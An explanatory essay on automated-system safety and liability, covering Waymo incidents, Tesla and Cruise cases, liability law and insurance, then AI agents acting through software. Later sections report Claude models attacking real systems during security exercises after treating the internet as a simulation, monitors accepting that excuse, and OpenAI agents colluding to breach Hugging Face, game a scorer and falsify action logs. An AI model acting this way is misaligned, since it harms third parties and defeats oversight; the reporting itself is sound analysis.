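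One later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on the morning of January 12, before any other vehicle did. The car then sent a query to Waymo's remote staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software had been right to stop, and testing it alone would not have found this fault, which also required a wrong answer from a person.

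The NTSB had still not determined a probable cause in September 2026. On November 9, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had fixed the defect in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation.

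Waymo's one widely reported collision with a schoolchild raises a different problem, that of stopping distance. On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, got out of a car near her school and hurried across the road between two vehicles. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that an empty Waymo car approaching at 17 mph braked but hit her, and that she reported minor injuries. At that speed, the braking formula gives a stopping distance of 3.7 metres on a dry road, so if she appeared any closer than that, only a slower approach could have prevented the collision. At 10 mph, the car would have needed 1.3 metres.

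The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough with a school, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). A simulator can calculate what would have happened at each speed, but people have to decide how slowly a car should pass a school when children are arriving.

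### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo has since begun driverless service on freeways, which both crash comparisons left out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in the spring of 2026 when Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. In six, in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

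Five of the Phoenix cases happened on one day, and all seven of the Bay Area cases happened on another. Human drivers make mistakes at different times and places, but every car in a fleet runs much the same policy, so if one misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. An average crash rate doesn't show this clustering, which matters a great deal to people working on a closed road.

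Waymo suspended its freeway driving, installed new software by the end of June and resumed. In November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Nobody was hurt. California banned the company's cars from its freeways starting November 11, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo restricted freeway driving in its other markets, then recalled 4,488 vehicles over 11 entries into closed lanes. It had no final fix in late November, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

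### Shrinking the area instead of the gap

After both the flood and the freeway closures, Waymo began by restricting where and when its cars could drive. Maloney and colleagues similarly limited their robotic fish's tail to movements they had measured in real water.

The best explanation of Waymo's record is probably that its cars stay within conditions engineers have checked. The cars have driven tens of millions of miles on mapped city streets, where they meet few situations that nobody has tested, and they crash much less than people do. The remaining failures involve events that are rare on any one street, such as a flood, or rules that apply only temporarily or in particular places, such as those for a coned-off lane or a school bus with its stop arm out.

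Crash statistics are a poor way to find such failures. None of the school-bus violations in Waymo's 2025 recall caused a collision, so they would not appear in a crash rate. The evidence of the January violation in Austin came from video, and the bus carried cameras meant to catch drivers who ignore its stop arms. Waymo now operates in 15 cities, and not all of them will have cameras on their school buses.

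## Who pays when an automated system harms someone who never agreed to the risk?

If a driverless taxi injures a pedestrian, the company that runs it, or that company's insurer, is the most likely to pay. How much the pedestrian has to prove first depends on the country and, in the United States, on the state.

When a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian on a real street, the pedestrian may face hospital bills and lost wages, and residents may ask the city to ban the cars. A crash in a simulator has none of these consequences. A passenger has at least chosen the taxi and accepted the company's terms, but a pedestrian has agreed to nothing, so the pedestrian and the company cannot settle beforehand how much risk is acceptable or how much compensation an injury warrants. Courts and legislatures decide this through liability, a legal duty to pay for harm caused to others.

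### One crash under four rules

Suppose the car from earlier, which learned to brake on dry roads, is an empty robotaxi. On a wet road it brakes too late and hits a pedestrian at about 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Her medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $300,000.

A company is negligent if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. The pedestrian has to show that a careful company would have done something this one did not, such as testing the car on wet roads, and that this would have prevented the crash. That is easy here because everyone knows roads get wet. If the car had instead misread an unusual reflection, the company could reply that it had tested as thoroughly as anyone could expect. Law professor William Widen and engineer Philip Koopman have proposed that courts look at the driving instead. The company would be liable if a human who drove the same way would have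 been negligent, so the pedestrian would not have to argue about how engineers trained a neural network.

Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for harm its defective product causes, even to people who never bought it. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida's courts use for a defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The robotaxi is probably defective under both. People expect a taxi to stop for a pedestrian in the rain, and a car that started braking at 30 metres would have stopped in time, delaying the trip by only a few seconds. But the second test usually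 requires expert witnesses, who are expensive.

Strict liability makes whoever carries on an activity pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. American courts apply it to blasting but not to ordinary driving. If they applied it to robotaxis, an injured pedestrian would only have to prove that the taxi caused her injury and losses.

Compulsory insurance ensures there is money to collect once somebody is liable. A human driver in Texas must carry only $30,000 of coverage for one person's injuries, a tenth of what this pedestrian lost. Florida requires $1 million for a driverless taxi, and California requires $5 million.

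A pedestrian hit by an automated taxi in the United States can sue for both negligence and a defective product. If one company developed the driving system and runs the taxis, both claims are against that company. If different firms supplied the car, the sensors and the software, each can blame the others, which can delay any compensation.

### Two people beside a parked car

The best-known American verdict on automated driving involved a driver-assistance system, which leaves a human responsible for the car throughout. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and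 her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who then took Tesla to trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*. They argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Tesla blamed McGee alone, who had been pressing the accelerator and so overriding the car's own speed control and braking. The company's supporters say that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. That matters because Florida courts have to judge a design by the technical knowledge available when the company made the product.

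In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation, so Tesla owes about a third of it. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. Insurance Journal (2026) gives the amounts Tesla owes, and dividing Tesla's share of the compensation by 0.33 gives the full losses.

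| | Full losses | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | about $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, shared between them | | $200 million |
| Total | about $129 million | about $243 million |

Tesla refused to settle for $60 million before the $243 million verdict against it, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

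Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states sided with Tesla in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the "net compensatory damages". That limit would help Tesla only if the court based it on Tesla's share of the losses, which would cap punitive damages at about $128 million. Three times the full losses would be $387 million, more than the jury awarded. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

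Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company can behave badly even if the driver behaved worse.

The Chamber of Commerce's more practical objection is that automatic braking for things outside the lane would sometimes stop the car for no reason, and the car behind might hit it. If juries punish a company for leaving such features out of a car that already has some driver assistance, carmakers may decide to offer no driver assistance at all. The risk of false alarms is a fair objection to automatic braking, but a weaker one to a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road, because a false alarm from the camera need not affect how the car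 moves.

Whatever the appeals court decides, the case will be an imperfect guide to liability for driverless cars. Two thirds of the fault was assigned to a man who should have been watching the road, and a driverless taxi has nobody in that position.

Tesla has since settled other cases, including one over the death of Johna Story, 71. In 2023, she got out of her vehicle on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around cars that had crashed in sun glare. A Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving system, which also requires an attentive driver, hit and killed her. Hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes a second settlement in September, over a Model S on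 Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck at roughly 70 mph. That crash killed the car's own driver and seriously injured his brother. The judge had already ruled that the name "Autopilot" was plausibly misleading, so a jury would have heard about Tesla's marketing.

The terms of both settlements are secret, so other companies cannot find out how much Tesla paid. A settlement can get money to a family years earlier than a trial, but it leaves no ruling for later victims to rely on.

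### The Cruise crash

The robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had no driver in its car to share the blame when the car injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph.

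Engineers hired by Cruise found that the car had tracked her correctly until the other car hit her. It then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, and its software responded to side impacts by pulling over instead of staying put. It had also failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

Cruise published those findings in January 2024, along with the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of what Cruise staff had told regulators. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. Staff planned to play a video that showed it and answer any questions. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage shown to the department, which issues permits for driverless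 cars, ended when the car first stopped. The department learned of the dragging from another agency.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Smith (2024), a law scholar, pointed out that both Cruise and GM were the firm's clients. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with what Cruise later admitted. Its written report to the federal regulator, NHTSA, left out the dragging, as did another report ten days after the crash. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a statement by the US Attorney's Office in San Francisco.

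Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, Fortune (2024) reported. The settlement and the criminal fine together came to at most $12.5 million, which GM could easily afford. According to KQED, GM's shareholder reports show that Cruise had more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016, on revenue of less than $500 million.

Losing permission to drive did Cruise far more damage. On October 24, 2023, the California DMV immediately suspended the company's permit because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its cars nationwide. Its chief executive left, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff, according to another Fortune article (2024). GM (2024) ended its funding for the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the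 service.

The crash may not have been the only reason Cruise closed, since the company was also losing billions. But GM had planned for Cruise to earn $1 billion a year by 2025, which it could not do without a permit. Regulators can also act before anyone has an injury to sue over, as California did when it banned Waymo's cars from its freeways.

### Britain, the European Union and the American states

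The injured pedestrian would have a much easier claim in London than in Miami.

| | Who pays the pedestrian | What she has to prove | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The car's insurer, which can then claim from whoever was at fault | An approved car was driving itself and caused her injury | Insurance rule in force since 2021, rest of the newer Act due in 2027 |
| European Union | The manufacturer under EU law, or often the owner's insurer under national traffic law | A defect that caused her injury, though courts can sometimes presume it | New rules cover products sold from December 9, 2026 |
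| US states | Whoever she sues successfully, or that party's insurer | Usually negligence or a defect | In force, with large differences between states |

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim directly, and nobody has to prove carelessness or a defect first. The insurer, which has lawyers and engineers, can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault, but the victim does not have to wait for the result. A victim who was partly to blame receives less. The rule covers only cars that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves, so it would not have applied to McGee's Tesla. His ordinary insurer would have had to pay instead, because British drivers must carry unlimited cover for injuries to others.

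The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds rules about who is responsible for the driving. An approved car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drove itself. The Act also makes it a crime for such a company to withhold safety information from the authorities, which is close to what Cruise did. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it still needs detailed regulations. The government plans for the full system to be working in the second half of 2027, and it brought forward a permit scheme for pilot taxi services to 2026.

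The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, treats software, including AI, as a product. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation. Manufacturers remain liable for defects they introduce through later updates or leave in place by failing to issue a safety update. This suits driverless cars, because an update can quickly change how they behave.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the pedestrian only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise. In most member states, it can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the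 scientific knowledge of the time.

Products on the market before December 9 stay under the old rules, so cars on the same street will be subject to different rules for years. The European Commission also proposed a directive on negligence claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

In Germany, the keeper of a car is strictly liable for injuries it causes, and the maximum liability is twice as high if the car was driving itself. In *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets*, Herger (2026) considers liability a question that lawyers settled centuries ago. In September, Waymo announced that the insurer Allianz would help it cover its European fleet and handle claims. The arrangement should get victims paid, but somebody still has to decide how safe the cars must be.

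In the United States, how much a victim receives can depend on the state. Since 2023, a pedestrian in Florida who is more than half to blame for her injury has received nothing, while one in California who is 60% to blame still receives 40% of her losses. When several people are at fault, some states let the victim collect the full amount from any of them. Under that rule, Benavides's family and Angulo could have claimed the full $129 million from Tesla, minus whatever McGee had already paid. Meeting federal safety standards does not protect a carmaker from such claims.

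State legislators can change these rules. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

### What a precaution is worth

Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to avoid them. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

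B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

Suppose a fleet of robotaxis hits two pedestrians a year on wet roads, and each loses $300,000. Sensors that detect water on the road would cost $500,000 a year and prevent both crashes. The sensors are worth buying because they would prevent $600,000 in harm. A company that has to compensate every victim saves $100,000 a year by buying them.

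If only half of the victims collect, the company expects to pay $300,000 a year without the sensors. Leaving them out saves it $200,000 but makes everyone combined $100,000 worse off. The sensors save the company money only if more than five in six victims collect. One remedy is to double the damages for the half who collect, which brings the expected bill back to $600,000. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell defend punitive damages on this ground. They would multiply the compensation by 1/q, where q is the chance that the company has to pay.

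Strict liability also gives companies more reason to invent better precautions. Under negligence, a company that has taken every precaution a court would expect owes nothing for the crashes that still happen, so it has little to gain from preventing them. Strict liability makes it pay for those crashes too. This favours strict liability for new technologies, because the company knows more about possible precautions than any court does.

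But strict liability could also slow the spread of a safer technology. Suppose human taxi drivers injure four people in a city each year and are negligent in two of the cases, while robotaxis doing the same work would injure two people. If the robotaxi company is strictly liable, it pays for both injuries. The human drivers' insurers also pay for two, because the drivers are liable only when they are negligent. The company therefore gains no advantage from injuring half as many people.

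Insurance can turn the risk of crashes into a regular premium that is lower for safer cars. To set it, insurers need to know how often automated cars crash, who is responsible and what the damage costs. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an American insurers' association does not yet consider the claims data good enough to charge different rates for automated and human-driven miles.

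### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Victims often struggle to prove what happened because the company owns the data. In *Benavides*, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist. An independent researcher recovered it, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. The verdict came more than six years after the crash. The person closest to the machine can also be blamed. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

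The threat of liability also weakens when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. For example, an AI developer with $10 billion in assets might have a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm each year but save the developer only $5 million. A developer that considers only its own money will not take that precaution.

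An AI system that owns nothing has no money to lose, but its developer does. The developer can also retrain the system or switch it off, so liability can still influence how the system behaves while the developer controls it. If the system escapes that control, a lawsuit against the developer may not change what it does. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, which would give them something to lose by attacking people. But a bank account would also help a system carry out its plans, and the threat of losing it in court would do little to deter a system that expected to take control.

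### Making companies pay before a catastrophe

A company with $10 billion could not pay $1 trillion in damages, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no working court to order payment. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk before such a catastrophe happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends strict liability for harm from especially dangerous AI, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

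In the example above, the developer does not pay for $990 million of the expected harm each year. If the same weakness in its system causes ten smaller accidents a year, a court could add $99 million to the damages for each one. The developer would then pay the full cost of the risk while it still had the money, and the $50 million precaution would cost far less than the damages it avoided if it also prevented those accidents.

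The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, the right amount to add is only $990,000 per accident. A jury has no good way to choose between the two numbers, and estimates from experts on AI risk differ by at least as much.

American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require seriously bad conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. A punitive award of $99 million for an accident that caused $1 million in damage would be ninety-nine times the compensation. Tesla and its supporters are already contesting an award of less than five times the compensation.

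Large penalties for near misses would give developers a strong reason to hide them. Cruise left the dragging out of its report even though the fines at stake were small. A near miss that injures nobody usually produces no lawsuit, and a catastrophe may happen without any similar, smaller accidents first. Such penalties work best for dangers that cause smaller incidents early on. Some of these incidents may occur in software. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems.

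Compulsory insurance can take effect before an accident happens. Under Weil's proposal, developers of more dangerous systems would need more cover, and a developer that could not find an insurer could not release its system. Insurers would have their money at risk, so they might demand tests and inspections first. However, they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, so they could set them far too low or refuse to cover even fairly safe systems. Their capital is also limited, and one failure could affect thousands of their customers at once. Large companies could also afford the premiums more easily than small ones.

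The American nuclear industry has had a similar arrangement since 1957. Each large reactor's operator must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But the law also caps what the industry owes, so victims of a worse accident would depend on Congress for the rest. A similar cap for AI developers would leave the largest losses with people who had never agreed to the risk.

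## Does the gap disappear when an AI acts through software?

When an AI system only has to operate a computer, the gap between practice and reality nearly disappears. A practice computer can run the same programs as a real one, so a skill learned on one works on the other without new hardware. But people are still hard to simulate, and many jobs done on a computer depend on customers, suppliers or security staff.

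### Why computer skills transfer

A command that deletes a file on a practice server also deletes it on a real one. To see what this does to the dynamics gap, divide the state s into c, the contents of the computers, and h, everything else, which is mostly people and what they do. If the measure of difference D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice, the gap splits into two terms:

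G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(c′ | s, a) ‖ T_real(c′ | s, a) ) ] + E[ D( T_sim(h′ | c′, s, a) ‖ T_real(h′ | c′, s, a) ) ]

The first term is zero if both computers run the same software with the same settings. The second measures how differently simulated and real people respond to what the computer does.

Software also restores most of the conditions that made Go easy to learn. A program can quickly return a practice computer to an earlier state and run many copies of it at once. Success can also be scored exactly. In a common security exercise called capture the flag, the designers hide a secret piece of text on a target computer, and the AI system passes if it retrieves the text.

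Practising on a computer is harmless only while the computer is isolated from outside systems, and one wrong network setting can end that isolation. Unlike a simulated robot arm, which cannot break a real glass, an AI system practising on a computer with an open internet connection is already acting in the real world.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside firm. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts in its products, which is normal in such tests. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

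| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
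| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | Tested the internet and at first concluded that it was a complete replica |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library and entered a security company's database | Repeatedly called the internet a simulation |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had covered three of these cases in July. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it considered that explanation too generous because the explanation relied on the models' own written reasoning.

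The later investigation looked most closely at Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received from other systems, one at a time and without context. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the exercise, the model had clearly identified a system as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated the scanners as scripted actors.

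The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Telling it explicitly that the target was a live computer on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

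Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing (biased reasoning) and kept working on the task even when this could cause harm (recklessness). The company found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. It was unsure how sincere Mythos 5's stated belief was. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when promised privacy and 13% otherwise, but there was no evidence that it knew its reasoning was misleading.

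### When an AI takes reality for a simulation

A robot trained in a poor simulator fails because the world differs from what it learned, but an AI system that mistakes the world for a simulator may succeed at its task without considering the harm to third parties.

The weight of a possible harm depends on how likely it is, as in Learned Hand's formula. If solving an exercise is worth $30,000 and an action would do $1 million of harm to a real target, the system should stop whenever the chance that the target is real is above 3%. In one replay, a researcher asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target belonged to a real third party, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 to 2% or less. With the dollar values above, that revision would change the decision from stopping to continuing.

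Mythos 5 did worse than a system that followed this rule with a biased estimate of that chance. Stronger evidence led it to acknowledge more often that the internet might be real but barely changed its actions, so correcting an AI system's beliefs may not be enough. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% when the model had taken three turns since.

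Better simulators could make AI systems more likely to mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Engineers want practice environments to be realistic so that skills transfer, but a realistic exercise contains fewer clues that it is an exercise. After finding many real web addresses, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

This ambiguity also makes safety tests hard to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as an actual simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. So the test cannot show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

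A monitor can make the same error as the model it checks. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's explanation that nothing was real. In tests, the company's monitors that can block actions during a run did catch this kind of behavior reliably.

Anthropic believes that cutting the exercises off from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but some tests need a connection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own exercise, and the model took unauthorised actions there too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

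### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. A mistake about what was real does not explain this incident, the largest of 2026.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a security benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately. Errors in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and the agents assigned those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages,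 and about 700 of them joined the attack.

By then they could already produce the answers. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary with the same title that they found a way to cheat on any task within four hours. But they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answers they got by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions.

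As far as METR knows, OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. They misunderstood the exercise, but their computer skills still worked on another company's servers.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help one another. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and some succeeded on a small scale. Their target was the scorer, and Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

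METR could not run its own tests on the internal model that did most of the work. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. The agents had accessed five customer datasets.

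### California's lawsuit

Hugging Face had not agreed to the experiment, just as pedestrians do not agree to tests of driverless cars. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments.

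The complaint also alleges that there were victims besides Hugging Face, and lists foreign government databases of health information among the targets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

California relies on two state laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which Bonta says include misleading promises about safety. The other covers public nuisance, which is interference with rights that many people share, so the case does not depend on how much money one victim lost.

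The fines could be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court found that each defendant committed 80 violations, one per incident, the fines would total $400,000, about as much as METR's investigators used in computing credits during their six days. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could cost far more.

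OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and said that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's four cases support the claim that other laboratories have the problem, but they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI ignored warning signs in the weeks before the attack.

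### A simulated shop and a real one

Breaking into a computer depends mostly on how software behaves, whereas running a shop depends much more on people. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has had language models run shops in both a simulator and an office.

The simulator came first. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated vending machine business that starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. The model running it can search the web, send emails and check its balance. Another AI model writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers, and goods arrive a few days after an order. A separate AI program stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash.

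The customers are only a formula. For each product, an AI model estimates a usual price P₀, the usual daily sales q₀, and the price elasticity e, which states how strongly sales react to the price. A simplified version is

q = q₀ × [ 1 + e × (P − P₀) / P₀ ] × m

where q is the number sold at price P, and m adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of goods. Suppose a drink normally sells ten a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.40, which is 20% more, sales fall by 30% to seven. A customer in this simulator can decline to buy, but cannot ask for a discount.

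Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the nine models tested. It finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, while a person who tried the task once finished with $844. It was also erratic. In its shortest run, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. It then tried to contact the FBI because the simulator kept charging the daily fee.

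Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic and Andon Labs put a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the model to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model could search the web, keep notes, set prices and exchange messages with customers.

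| | Simulated shop | Real shop, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic employees |
| Physical work | An AI program | People |
| Money at the start | $500 | $1,000 |
| Value at the end | $2,218 on average | Under $800 |

The figures for the real shop come from Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*. The two shops used different models and ran for different lengths of time, so the difference between their results does not measure the performance gap. But the newer model lost money running the real shop, while its predecessor had made a large profit running the simulated one.

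Real customers did things the formula did not allow for. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and the model stocked these heavy metal blocks and sold them at a loss. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money* reports that it also gave discounts and sold goods below cost. At one point the model claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Engineers could now update the simulator to include customers who bargain and joke, just as they correct a robot's simulator after a real run. But unlike friction, customers adapt to the system they are dealing with, and those who find that a shopkeeper gives in to requests have a reason to make more of them. Anthropic's employees may have been unusually keen to test an AI shopkeeper, so an ordinary shop might lose less money to such requests.

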